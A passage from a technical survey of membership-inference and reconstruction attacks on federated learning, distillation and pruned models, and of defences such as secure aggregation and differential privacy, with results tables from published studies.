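| Purchases | 77.1% → 54.6% | 84.9% → 54.9% | 93.3% → 89.6% |
| House numbers | 64.8% → 55.6% | 67.3% → 53.1% | 95.9% → 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.9% → 57.0% | 80.5% → 57.8% | 88.4% → 80.1% |

In the attack on Cronus, the server trained a student model on the client's predictions and attacked the student, without using the client's own prediction for the record being tested. This attack was weak on average, but the results don't show what a server could learn by querying the client directly about that record.

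*A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested a stronger attacker that could query the client's model and had labelled examples of members and non-members. With ten clients training small image classifiers, the attack was 65.5% accurate against federated averaging, 51.8% against FedMD and 50.8% against FedED, in which the server trains an extra model on the clients' predictions.

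In these tests, sharing predictions also reduced test accuracy, from 66.8% with federated averaging to 47.5% with FedMD and 43.4% with FedED. Randomly cropping the training images gave federated averaging much of the same protection, lowering the attack's accuracy to 53.5%, and raised test accuracy to 73.2%. Some of the apparent benefit of sharing predictions may therefore come from comparing it with poorly regularised models.

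### How the public dataset can reveal a client's class mix

In *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025) studied a server that follows the training procedure but chooses the public records. They attacked FedMD, Cronus and DS-FL. DS-FL is a similar scheme that sharpens the averaged predictions so that they favour fewer classes.

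One of their attacks estimates what share of a client's private data belongs to each class. This could reveal, for example, which diseases a hospital treats most often. The server picks a public set $D$ with equal numbers from every class, converts the client's raw outputs $z(x)$ to probabilities, and averages them:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \text{softmax}(z(x)).$$

The estimate works because a model tends to favour the classes it saw most in training. In one example, a classifier trained mostly on cats and trucks gave pictures of horses average probabilities of 57% for "horse", 22% for "cat" and 7% for "truck".

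On CIFAR-10, with very uneven classes, the largest error in estimating any class's share averaged 16 percentage points for DS-FL clients, compared with 57 points for random guesses. Random guesses are a weak baseline when the classes are nearly even, because guessing equal shares would be close to the truth.

### Asking a client about the record itself

To infer membership, the server adds a candidate record to the public set and collects each client's prediction on it. This gives the server black-box access to every client's model, even though no client shares its model. Because each public set contains thousands of records, the server can test many candidates in one round.

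The server still has to estimate how confident a client's model would be if the client had not trained it on the record. Shi and colleagues adapted the offline version of LiRA in two ways.

Co-op LiRA uses other clients' models for comparison, much as FedMIA uses their weight updates. The server compares the target client only with clients whose estimated class mix is similar, then checks whether the target's model gives the record an unusually confident prediction. The attack requires no extra training. It works best when many clients have similar data and few hold the same records.

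Their distillation-based LiRA creates its own comparison models:

1. Collect the target client's predictions on the public records, including the record under test.
2. Leave out that record and train 32 student models, each on the client's predictions for a random 80% of the public set.
3. Fit a normal curve to the students' scores on the record.
4. Call the record a member if the client's own score is unusually high on this curve.

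The students learn much of the client's general behaviour, including its bias towards common classes, but are never trained on its prediction for the record. However, Jagielski and colleagues showed that a student can inherit some of its teacher's membership signal, which would raise the students' scores on members too and make the attack less sensitive.

In the experiments, ten clients shared 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, with similar arrangements for the other datasets. On CIFAR-10 with nearly even classes, Co-op LiRA found 5.8% to 6.7% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table gives the results after the first round for distillation-based LiRA at the same false positive rate.

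| Private data | Class split | FedMD | DS-FL | Cronus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Nearly even | 10.4% | 19.4% | 14.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Moderately uneven | 8.1% | 11.3% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Very uneven | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the public set | Nearly even | 1.5% | 10.9% | 5.5% |
| CINIC-10 | Nearly even | 3.1% | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Small images of clothing | Nearly even | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
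| Purchases | Nearly even | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.9% |

On CIFAR-10 with nearly even classes, the attack on Cronus was 78.5% accurate, compared with 57.0% in the original tests. The networks and the amount of data per client differed, so the direct query may not explain the whole increase. Still, the result shows that a client in Cronus can leak far more than the original tests suggested.

This attack was weaker when classes were unevenly distributed across clients. Shi and colleagues explain that a model trained mostly on one client's cats is also very confident about new cats, so that client's members stand out less. Uneven classes made FedMIA stronger, partly because its members and non-members then had different class mixes.

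The attack was weakest against FedMD on CIFAR-10 with nearly even classes, partly because FedMD's clients train on the labelled public set before they start collaborating. If that set contains the candidate records, every client has trained on them, whether or not they are also in its private data. A server could avoid this by adding the candidates after this initial training, though clients might notice the new records.

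Leakage in DS-FL rose with more local training. On CIFAR-10 with moderately uneven classes, the share of members found at a false positive rate of 1% increased from 8.1% with two local passes per round to 15.4% with six. Over many rounds, distillation-based LiRA became less effective and then levelled off, probably because learning from the averaged predictions reduced each client's overfitting. Co-op LiRA's effectiveness stayed about the same over the rounds.

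It is unclear how much safer these schemes are than sharing weights. Shi and colleagues did not run their attacks on clients that shared weights. Zhu and colleagues identified up to 68.7% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% when clients shared weights, but they used CIFAR-100 and combined information from 300 training rounds.

### Refusing to answer, and attacks by fellow clients

A client could refuse to answer questions about public records that also appear in its private data. But refusing only for those records would reveal their membership, so the client would also have to withhold other answers.

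Shi and colleagues tested two ways for the server to infer a record's membership when the client refuses to give a prediction for it. The server can train a student model on the client's other predictions and query the student on the record, or it can query the client on slightly noisy copies of the record. With co-op LiRA on CIFAR-10, these methods identified 4.5% and 4.2% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 20% to 22% when clients answered directly. Refusing reduces the leakage but does not remove it. *FedAUXfdp* (2022) combines differential privacy with a single exchange of predictions, which gives a privacy guarantee that holds for any query the server sends.

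Fellow clients can attack too. In FedMD they receive only the averaged predictions, but each client can subtract its own contribution, just as it can with averaged weights. *FD-Leaks* (Yang, Zhao and Zhang, 2023) proposes an attack in which a malicious client uses its own model to learn how predictions differ between members and non-members. Shi and colleagues cite an accuracy of up to 75% for this attack on CIFAR-100, and 67.0% for another client-side attack, MIA-FedDL.

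*GradDiff* (2024) presents a gradient-based attack that either a client or the server can run, and an active version that alters the target model to extract more information. Shi and colleagues report accuracies of 67.1% and 79.1% for GradDiff on CIFAR-10 against two other distillation schemes. Both MIA-FedDL and GradDiff need data resembling the target client's, which is hard to obtain when clients hold very different records.

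Shared predictions can also expose the content of private records. *Breaching FedMD* describes how a malicious server can train a network to recover private images from the clients' raw outputs. Reconstructing a record requires much more information than determining whether it was in the training data.

### Why the largest changes can keep the membership signal

In update sparsification, a client calculates a full update but sends only part of it. A common method, top-k sparsification, keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values and sends them with their positions. For a model with 11 million weights, keeping 1% means sending 110,000 values.

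Small entries make up most of an update but may contain little of the membership signal. To see why, take the idealised client from the cosine attack, with 5,000 records and a network of a million weights. Suppose every entry of every record's gradient is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, and the client's update $u$ is the sum of these gradients. The server multiplies each entry it receives by the matching entry of the candidate record's gradient $g$ and adds the results:

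$$\sum_{j \in S} u_j\, g_j,$$

where $S$ is the set of positions sent. As in the full cosine attack, this sum tends to be positive for members and averages zero for non-members. The gap between members and non-members, in standard deviations, is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{E \times 1{,}000{,}000}{5{,}000}},$$

where $E$ is the share of the update's squared length that the client sends. A random 1% of the entries contains 1% of the squared length, but the largest 1% contains about 8.4%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this gives:

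| Entries sent | Members found, random entries | Members found, largest entries |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| 10% | 92% | Nearly all |
| 1% | 5% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 7% |

Real gradients are much harder to exploit, as the cosine attack's weak results from a single round showed, so these percentages do not predict how well a real attack would work. But they illustrate how an update can lose 99% of its entries without losing 99% of the signal, since the entries that help the model learn most can also be the most useful to an attacker.

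Top-k sparsification may also protect unusual records less than ordinary ones. A mislabelled or rare record often has a large gradient, so it has more influence over which entries are sent. A server that collects sparse updates over many rounds can recover some of the signal missing from each one.

### When the choice of entries reveals private data

The positions a client sends in a sparse update can reveal information even without the values. Suppose a language model has a separate row of weights for each word, and training changes only the rows for words in the client's text. The positions of the changed rows then show which words the client used.

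Top-k sparsification is a post-processing of the full update, so the positions and values together can't reveal more than the full update would. But if the client chooses the positions from its raw update and then adds noise only to the values, the noise doesn't hide which positions it chose, so any differential privacy guarantee must cover both the positions and the values.

Choosing positions at random avoids this leak but usually discards more useful information. Pruning involves a similar choice. SynFlow selects which weights to keep without using the data, while LotteryFL gives each client a personalised mask, which can reveal more about that client than a mask shared by all clients.

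### Reconstruction from pruned updates

Federated pruning removes weights while training continues, so clients keep using their private data after each change to the pruning mask. This resembles retraining an ordinary pruned model, except that the server can observe each client's weights after every round.

*PriPrune* (Chu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measured how well a curious server could reconstruct private images from six kinds of pruned federated learning. It used gradient inversion, which starts with a random image and adjusts it until its gradient resembles the client's update.

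The standard attack failed even when random pruning removed only 20% of the weights. Chu and colleagues got much better results by having the server read the mask from the zeros in the client's model and compare gradients only at the surviving weights. Reconstruction quality fell as pruning increased, but the server could still recover some of the client's data at 90% pruning. Pruning had left private information that the first attack missed because it ignored the mask.

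Larger batches reduced leakage, while larger models and more rounds increased it. The main CIFAR-10 experiments used batches of one image, the easiest case for an attacker, so they are weak evidence about leakage from clients that combine many images in each update. The tests on handwritten characters used batches of 20.

Chu and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how much information a pruned update can reveal in one round:

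$$I \le d^*\log(2\pi e) - 2\log B + \frac{1-p}{2\ln 2} + 2\Delta + 1.$$

Here $p$ is the share of weights removed, $B$ is the batch size, $d^*$ is the number of non-redundant entries in the gradient, and $\Delta$ depends on how those entries vary together. With the other terms fixed, raising $p$ from 10% to 90% lowers the limit by only 0.58 bits, while each entry counted in $d^*$ adds about 4.1 bits. The formula therefore gives little reason to think that pruning itself provides strong protection.

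The proof also appears to treat the whole mask as one yes-or-no choice. A mask covering millions of weights can contain far more information than that, especially if the client uses private data to choose it, so the experiments are better evidence than the formula.

Two of the pruning methods, PruneFL and FedDST, keep the weights with the largest gradients, which are the most useful for reconstruction. Removing those weights improved privacy the most but also reduced accuracy the most. In Chu and colleagues' defence, PriPrune, clients withhold many of these weights from the server but still use them in their own training. On handwritten characters, PriPrune improved the privacy measure by 36.3% over PruneFL without reducing accuracy.

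These results measure image reconstruction rather than membership inference. Recovering a recognisable private image also reveals to the server that the image was in the client's data, but an update may contain too little information to reconstruct an image and still enough to confirm that a known image was used. A defence that makes reconstructed images blurrier may therefore do little against membership inference.

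Shao and colleagues did measure membership leakage from a different kind of compressed update, in which clients sent every entry but stored each one in only 4 bits. Attack accuracy fell from 65.5% to 57.1%, but test accuracy also fell, from 66.8% to 58.8%. The models may have leaked less partly because they had learned less. The random cropping described earlier protected members better and improved test accuracy.

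## Secure aggregation and differential privacy in federated training

The strongest attacks by a federated server examine each client's update separately. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the server only the sum of the updates. Differential privacy adds noise, which limits how much the sum can reveal. A federation can use either or both.

### Masks that cancel

Suppose three hospitals have updates of 5, 3 and 4 for one weight. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

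| Hospital | Update | First mask | Second mask | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +20 (shared with B) | −7 (shared with C) | 18 |
| B | 3 | −20 (shared with A) | +11 (shared with C) | −6 |
| C | 4 | +7 (shared with A) | −11 (shared with B) | 0 |
| Sum | 12 | | | 12 |

The server receives 18, −6 and 0. It can learn nothing about the separate updates from these values, but the masks cancel when it adds them, leaving the sum of the updates, 12. Real protocols mask every weight this way, using whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit like the hours on a clock.

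*Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) tested how well masks hide individual updates on CIFAR-10. When the attacker saw unmasked updates, 61% to 70% of the records it labelled as members were in the training data. With masked updates, the figure was about 50%, the same as guessing.

*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes two aims of secure aggregation. Adding many updates together should obscure what each one contains, and the server should not be able to tell which client any leaked information came from. The masks achieve the second aim directly. If the server finds traces of a patient's record in the sum, it learns that one of the three hospitals holds the record but not which one. Whether the first aim is met depends on what the sum contains, which the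 masks do not change.

A server that sees only the sum of the clients' updates is in much the same position as a client, and clients' attacks were weaker than the server's in Nasr and colleagues' experiments. But the server can also estimate one client's update by comparing rounds. If hospital C misses the next round and the sum drops from 12 to 8, C's update was probably close to 4, though the other updates will have changed a little too.

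According to *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023), secure aggregation gives strictly weaker confidentiality than differential privacy. Secure aggregation has become standard in federated learning because it needs little extra computation and doesn't reduce the model's accuracy.

### Telling two updates apart in a sum

Many researchers assumed that a sum over dozens of clients hides each update well, at least within one round. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) measured the leakage with mutual information. Mutual information is an average, so it can be small even if some updates are easy to recognise.

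Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, looked at the worst case. They treat the other clients' updates as the only noise protecting the target client. The server knows two candidate updates, one of which the target sent, and has to guess which one from the sum:

1. Simulate local training on similar data to produce 25,000 sample updates, and estimate their mean and covariance.
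2. Multiply both by the number of other clients. This describes the sum of their updates, which is close to a normal distribution when there are many clients.
3. Subtract each candidate from the sum that the server received.
4. Choose the candidate whose remainder is more likely under that distribution. A threshold sets the balance between the two kinds of error.

The server ran the attack on the first round of training, with 60 to 90 clients taking part. On Adult, a dataset with 104 features and two classes, the model had 210 weights, and the server's false positive and false negative rates could both be as low as 0.5%. Going from 60 to 90 clients improved privacy only slightly. On handwritten digits, where the model had 7,850 weights, the server made even fewer errors.

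Ngo and colleagues also converted the error rates into differential privacy parameters. On Adult, any guarantee with an epsilon of 7 would need a delta above 0.1, which is far too large to be useful. The true epsilon may be much higher, because 5,000 trials can't establish a value above about 7.2.

More weights make the guess easier because each one gives the server another small clue. Suppose every client changes a weight by either +1 or −1. With 89 other clients, their total has a standard deviation of about 9.4, so a difference of 2 in the target's update is hard to see. If the two candidates differ in this way on $d$ independent weights, the evidence grows with $\sqrt{d}$. For $n$ other clients, Ngo and colleagues show that the most different pair of possible updates is at least this many standard deviations apart:

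$$\Delta \ge 2\sqrt{d/n}.$$

The table applies the formula to 89 other clients.

| Weights | Minimum separation | Correct identifications at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.8% |
| 210 | 3.1 | 49% |
| 7,850 | 18.8 | Nearly all |

A federation would need at least 31,400 other clients to bring the separation down to 1 for the digits model, and 44 million for a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. Aggregating the model in smaller pieces doesn't help, because the leakage from the pieces adds up.

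The server in this experiment had to choose between two complete client updates, which the researchers picked as the most distinguishable pair from thousands of samples. The results show that secure aggregation can't guarantee to hide a client's whole contribution, but they don't measure how many individual records a server could find. A single record may be better hidden, because each Adult client had about 300 records and adding or removing one would change its update by much less than the difference between the two test updates. In other respects the test favoured the clients, because it covered only one round and assumed that their updates were independent.

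A dishonest server can defeat the purpose of secure aggregation altogether, even when the cryptography works perfectly, as Pasquini and colleagues showed.

### A sum that exposes individual records

Malpetti, Berchtold and colleagues (2026), in *FPLIER*, studied a federation where a securely aggregated sum can reveal single records. Their method finds patterns in gene-expression data, which record how active each gene is in a tissue sample. Each client arranges its data in a matrix $Y_i$, with one row per gene and one column per sample. At the start of training, the server receives

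$$YY^{\top} = \sum_i Y_i Y_i^{\top}.$$

The server never sees any client's own matrix, but it can calculate the subspace spanned by all the training samples and measure how far a candidate lies from it, much as ProjRes does with text. The attack fails once the training samples span the whole space, which takes at least as many samples as genes.

Malpetti and colleagues simulated two groups of institutions, one with kidney cancer data and one with leukaemia and sepsis data. They changed the ratio of samples to genes by adding public samples or keeping only the most variable genes.

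| Data | Genes | Samples without public data (ratio) | Samples when the ratio first passed 1 (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cancers, all genes | 18,113 | 927 (0.05) | Never; at most 10,211 (0.56) |
| Kidney cancers, fewer genes | 2,000 | 927 (0.46) | 2,322 (1.16) |
| Leukaemia and sepsis | 6,574 | 937 (0.14) | 7,416 (1.13) |

The attack's AUC was close to 1 until samples outnumbered genes, then dropped to about 0.5. With all 18,113 kidney genes, the attack remained highly effective even when the full public dataset was used. A different attack on the finished model weakened more gradually as samples were added, and it hardly weakened for two of the four clients in the leukaemia and sepsis group.

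Malpetti and colleagues recommend keeping the ratio well above 1. This defeats their attack, but the sum still contains information about members. When $YY^{\top}$ can be inverted, a server could instead give each candidate $y$ the score

$$y^{\top}(YY^{\top})^{-1}y.$$

Including a sample in the training data lowers its score from $q$ to $q/(1+q)$, so no member can score above 1. If the data were normally distributed, with 2,322 samples and 2,000 genes, members would score about 0.86 on average and non-members about 6.2. With 10,211 samples, the averages would be 0.20 and 0.24. Real gene-expression data are less regular, and rounding in the protocol could change the scores. Even so, the federation should test this attack before relying on the ratio.

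The protection from public data also depends on the server not knowing exactly which public samples the clients used. If the server could identify them, it could subtract their contribution and attack a sum built from private samples alone. To prevent this, each client secretly holds back a tenth of its data.

### Who adds the noise, and what it protects

*Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) distinguishes two places to add noise. In local differential privacy, each client adds noise to its update before sending it, so the client doesn't have to trust the server. In central differential privacy, a trusted server combines the updates and then adds noise to the result.

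Local noise reduces accuracy more than noise added by a trusted server because it accumulates. Suppose hiding one client's contribution takes noise with a standard deviation of 1. A trusted server adds this noise once to the sum of 100 updates. If each client adds the same amount independently, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 10.

With secure aggregation, clients can add much less noise. Each of the 100 clients adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1, which gives the sum the required standard deviation of 1. Individual updates have too little noise to be safe on their own, but an honest server sees only the sum. The clients still have to trust each other to add their share of the noise and keep it secret from the server, because any who don't weaken everyone's protection.

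A federation also has to decide what the guarantee covers. Record-level differential privacy limits the effect of adding or removing one record. Client-level differential privacy limits the effect of adding or removing all of a client's data, so it can hide whether the client took part at all. Tran, Milanova and Patterson (2026), in *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization*, give the noise that their method needs for each:

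$$\sigma_{\text{record}} \ge c\,\frac{q_c\, q_s\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{client}} \ge c\,\frac{q_c\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $q_c$ is the chance that a client takes part in a round, $q_s$ is the chance that a batch includes a given record, and $c$ is a constant. If each batch contains 1% of a client's records, client-level protection needs about 100 times as much noise as record-level protection. The record-level formula counts only one batch per client per round. A client that trains on several batches uses its records more often and would need more noise for the same epsilon.

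Client-level protection suits a federation of many phones, where each client is one person and no client contributes much to the total. It is much harder to use with a few hospitals, because noise large enough to hide one of them also hides most of what the group has learned. Chang and colleagues found that, with few participants, client-level protection left accuracy close to random guessing even at an epsilon of 100. Record-level DP-SGD also left the shared models less accurate than models the participants could train alone.

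Neither record-level nor client-level privacy exactly fits a patient with records at several hospitals. A record-level epsilon of 1 can grow to 10 for someone with ten records. Suri and colleagues tested a guarantee that covers all of one person's records, which brought their attack close to random guessing but considerably reduced model accuracy. Local noise that hid each client's entire dataset removed the risk completely, but it reduced model accuracy so much that they considered it impractical.

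The measured protection against attacks depends on what the server is allowed to do. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) found that both local and central noise reduced white-box membership inference, but neither prevented attacks that infer general properties of a client's data. In *Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2023) tested a dishonest server against clients that add noise to their records before training. The attack still had a high success rate, and enough noise to stop it would have significantly damaged the model.

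### The NIST genomics challenge

In 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, invited teams to attack federated models trained on genetic data. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes the attack that came first overall in the membership inference track.

Four clients trained models to predict the colour of soybean seed coats from 125,767 gene variants. Each attacker acted as a server that could query every client's model and had the help of one dishonest client. The attackers had to decide which client, if any, had trained on each of 73 records. They were tested on three versions of the models, one without differential privacy, one with an epsilon of 200 and one with an epsilon of 10. In both protected versions, the clients added noise during their own training.

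There was too little data to train reliable shadow models. The winning attack instead used stacking, in which one classifier learns to combine the outputs of others:

1. For each client, train seven different classifiers to separate records that might be members from known non-members. About 43% of the supposed members of the dishonest client were not members, so these labels were unreliable.
2. Describe each record by the seven classifiers' outputs and the client model's loss.
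3. Train a final classifier on the dishonest client's records, whose true membership the attacker knows.
4. Adjust this classifier to each other client using known non-members, then assign each challenge record to the client with the highest score, or to none if the scores are too low or too similar.

The table gives the stacking attack's accuracy on the challenge records, where random assignment would be right about 26% of the time. The middle columns come from a separate test of 13 members and 103 non-members on the dishonest client's model. The attacker could mislabel at most one non-member as a member. The loss-based attack is a simplified form of LiRA that uses no shadow models.

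| Epsilon | Challenge records correct | Members found, stacking | Members found, loss-based | Accuracy at predicting seed colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 53.4% | 6 of 13 | 12 of 13 | About 93% |
| 200 | 38.4% | 4 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 80–85% |
| 10 | 24.7% | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 16–47% |

At an epsilon of 200, a developer who tested only the loss-based attack would have concluded that the model was safe, but stacking found four members. With only 13 members, these results are evidence of some leakage but do not measure it precisely. On the challenge records at this setting, stacking's lead over the next-best attack, which scored 28.8%, could have been due to chance.

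Differential privacy guarantees no useful limit on the attack at either epsilon, so the protection at an epsilon of 10 was only observed experimentally. The model trained at that epsilon had also learned very little. In de Carvalho Bertoli's simulation of full federated training (last column), models with an epsilon of 10 were sometimes less accurate than random guessing among the four colours.

The challenge models trained for 100 passes over small datasets, which encourages overfitting and helps the attacker. The protected models also used a different optimiser and normalised data inside the network differently, so noise may not explain the whole drop between the first two rows. No model had an epsilon between 10 and 200, which leaves open whether a value in that range would have given both reasonable accuracy and good protection.

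### Noise in federated LoRA

LoRA creates a particular problem for differential privacy because multiplying its two matrices, $B$ and $A$, also multiplies any noise in them. In *DP-FedLoRA* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025), each client adds noise to both matrices before sending them. If the noise is $\beta$ and $\alpha$, the model receives

$$(B+\beta)(A+\alpha) = BA + B\alpha + \beta A + \beta\alpha.$$

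The three extra terms average to zero, but they make the result more variable. The last term is present even if the client has learned nothing.

Tran and colleagues instead use a trusted server, which multiplies each client's matrices together, limits the size of the result and averages the results across clients. It then splits the average into two new matrices, adding noise during the split. At an epsilon of 3, this method reached an average accuracy of 85.2% on four language tasks. Adding the noise to the matrices after the split gave only 60.6%, because it takes much more noise to provide the same privacy guarantee that way.

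They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, with six clients and record-level protection. An outsider then ran three attacks on the released model.

| Epsilon | Attack accuracy | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Up to 61% | 89.5% |
| 9 | About 50% | 87.1% |
| 6 | About 50% | 86.6% |
| 3 | About 50% | 85.2% |

Although the average was about 50%, the loss-based attack's curve was still somewhat above random guessing at an epsilon of 9. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the formal bound means that any attack can correctly identify at most about 2% of members for an epsilon of 3, but up to 40% for an epsilon of 6. These limits apply only if the stated epsilons account for every batch the clients used. They also cover only the released model, because the server sees each client's update before adding noise.

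Similar epsilons reduced accuracy far less for RoBERTa than for the soybean models. RoBERTa was already pretrained on public text and trained only a small set of new weights, whereas the soybean models were trained from scratch with many more features than records. The trusted server also added noise once per round to the combined update, while each soybean client added its own noise throughout training.

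## Which defences carry over from one pipeline to another

A defence carries over to a new pipeline if it limits every use of the private data in that pipeline and everything the new attacker can see. Stopping the first round of training early does not limit how the retraining after pruning uses the data. Hiding a model's confidence scores can stop an outsider who queries it over the internet, but a federated server holds the weights and can compute the scores itself.

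The table applies this test to seven kinds of defence. "Proved" means a theorem covers the combination under the stated condition. "Measured" means researchers attacked the combination, whether or not the defence held. "Untested" means the studies behind the table contain neither such a theorem nor such an attack.

| Defence | Pruning | Distillation | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | Proved, if training and retraining both use it | Proved for the teacher set if the teacher uses it and the student set is separate; a private student set needs its own noise | Proved, if the noise covers every round and everything the attacker sees |
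| Early stopping and weight decay | Measured: LiRA still found many members in the tests of Shang and colleagues | Untested | Measured indirectly: Nasr and colleagues' attack was much weaker when it saw only early rounds |
| Confidence penalties | Measured: PPB lowered the accuracy of adaptive attacks in Yuan and Zhang's tests | Untested | Measured: mixed results against trajectory attacks |
| Output masking | Untested, and no help if the attacker has the weights | Measured: masking the teacher's answers stopped a black-box attack | Measured where clients share predictions: refusing to answer reduced leakage; no help where they share weights |
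| Distillation | Untested | Measured: lower average leakage, but some records stay exposed; proved for PATE | Measured: the predictions that clients share still exposed some members |
| Pruning | Measured: attack accuracy fell by up to 13.6 points in the tests of Wang and colleagues and rose in others | Untested | Measured: sending only the larger entries of an update did not reduce leakage |
| Secure aggregation | No role, because one developer holds all the data | No role with a single teacher | Proved to hide separate updates from an honest server; measured leakage from the sum |

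### Adding up the privacy budget

DP-SGD is the only defence in the table with a proof in every column, but each proof covers only the records used in the DP-SGD training. If a hospital uses DP-SGD to train a teacher on its patients' charts with an epsilon of 4, the post-processing rule extends the same guarantee for those patients to any student distilled from that teacher on separate records. If the student's own records are also private, training the student requires DP-SGD too.

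If the student's training also has an epsilon of 4, a patient with a chart in only one of the two sets has a total epsilon of 4, because only one stage used the chart. A patient whose chart is in both has a total of 8 under basic composition, which adds the epsilons.

The same arithmetic applies when a developer prunes a model and retrains it on the same charts. To keep the total at 4, the developer could give each round of training an epsilon of 2, which would mean more noise in both.

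Basic composition overstates the privacy loss. If each stage had an epsilon of 4 at a delta of $10^{-5}$ and added Gaussian noise only once, an exact calculation would give a total epsilon of about 6.0 at the same delta. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this would cap an attack's true positive rate at about 40%, which is still a weak guarantee.

Mireshghallah and colleagues add up the privacy loss from each stage for this reason. Their theorem for distillation includes three stages: training the teacher, choosing the student's starting weights, and training the student. The starting weights matter because a developer may copy them from a teacher that has already seen the private data. If that teacher was trained with DP-SGD, copying its weights adds nothing to the total.

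### Why noise on the student alone can fail

A developer can't save privacy budget by training the teacher normally and using DP-SGD only for the student if both train on the same private data, as Mireshghallah and colleagues explain. DP-SGD limits how far one record's own gradient can move the student. But an unprotected teacher's answers depend on its whole training set, so one record can also change the labels the teacher gives to all the others.

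When DP-SGD trains the student on a batch of 100 records and clips each gradient to length $C$, its noise is meant to hide a change of at most $C$ in the sum of the gradients. But removing one chart from the teacher's training set could change the teacher's labels for all 100 records. Each clipped gradient could then move by up to $2C$, and the sum by up to $200C$.

The same problem can arise when the student is trained only on synthetic data. *Model Conversion via Differentially Private Data-Free Distillation* (2023) proposes turning a sensitive teacher into a private student by running both models on synthetic records and adding noise to clipped gradients. The private records are the teacher's training records, and any one of them could affect the teacher's answers on every synthetic record. The noise therefore has to be large enough to cover all those changes together, rather than the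 change on a single synthetic record.

### Compressing language models under a fixed budget

Mireshghallah and colleagues compared several ways of halving BERT while keeping epsilon below 4.25. They averaged accuracy over four language tasks:

| Model | Teacher during private training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full BERT | None | 85.2% |
| BERT with half its weights pruned individually | None | 83.5% |
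| DistilBERT, a half-depth model distilled earlier on public text | None | 81.9% |
| DistilBERT | BERT trained with DP-SGD | 81.5% |
| BERT with six of its twelve layers pruned one at a time | None | 81.0% |
| Six layers copied from public BERT | BERT trained with DP-SGD | 80.3% |
| Six layers copied from public BERT | None | 80.0% |

Private distillation added only 0.3 points for the six-layer model and lowered DistilBERT's score by 0.4 points, although it required training two models privately. Even a better, unprotected teacher raised the six-layer student only to 81.1%, which was not enough to match pruning. Starting weights mattered much more, as students with random starting weights did far worse than the others, with or without a teacher.

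The pruned models kept more of BERT's public pretraining. Removing individual weights gave the best accuracy, but ordinary hardware may not run the resulting model faster because the zeros are scattered through every layer.

Later methods avoid using DP-SGD to train both the teacher and the student. DistilDP, from *Differentially Private Knowledge Distillation via Synthetic Text Generation* (2024), uses it only for the teacher. The teacher then generates synthetic text, and the student is trained on that text and the teacher's probabilities. Because the student never uses the private text, the post-processing rule extends the teacher's privacy guarantee to the synthetic text and the student.

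*DP-OPD* (Khadem, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) instead adds noise only to the student's training. The teacher is a public model, or one trained without the private data, and its weights stay fixed. The method is a form of on-policy distillation, with prompts taken from the private records. Because the teacher was not trained on those records, each record affects only its own gradient at a given step, and DP-SGD can limit the record's influence in the usual way.

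The table gives perplexity (lower is better) on new text at an epsilon of 2. The student has 82 million weights and the teacher 774 million.

| Method | Model trained with DP-SGD | Yelp reviews | Patent abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | Student | 48.12 | 41.80 |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues' distillation | Teacher and student | 46.16 | 41.20 |
| DistilDP | Teacher | 44.15 | 32.43 |
| DP-OPD | Student | 41.68 | 30.63 |

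The order fits the argument about budgets, since the two methods that use DP-SGD once with a teacher beat the one that uses it twice. The lead over DistilDP is less certain. Khadem and colleagues took the first three rows from the DistilDP paper instead of rerunning the methods. When they tested different divergences on patents, only forward KL beat DistilDP, and the other four settings gave perplexities of 32.63 to 34.31. They also attribute the headline result of 30.63 to a setting halfway between forward and reverse KL, but the same figure appears under forward KL in those tests.

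Perplexity may also understate how much performance a student model loses when it is trained with differential privacy. Lu and colleagues found that differential privacy removed most of the benefit of on-policy distillation on maths and medical questions, even at an epsilon of about 8.

Pruning can make DP-SGD work better. The algorithm adds noise to every weight it trains, so the noise for $d$ weights has length about $\sigma C\sqrt{d}$, while each record's gradient has length at most $C$ regardless of $d$. Training 10,000 weights instead of a million cuts the length of the noise to a tenth. *Differential Privacy Meets Neural Network Pruning* (2023) reports that both forms of pruning it tested improved the network's performance at a given privacy level. The developer has to choose which weights to train without looking at the private data, or count that choice against the same privacy budget.

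### Centralised defences against trajectory attacks

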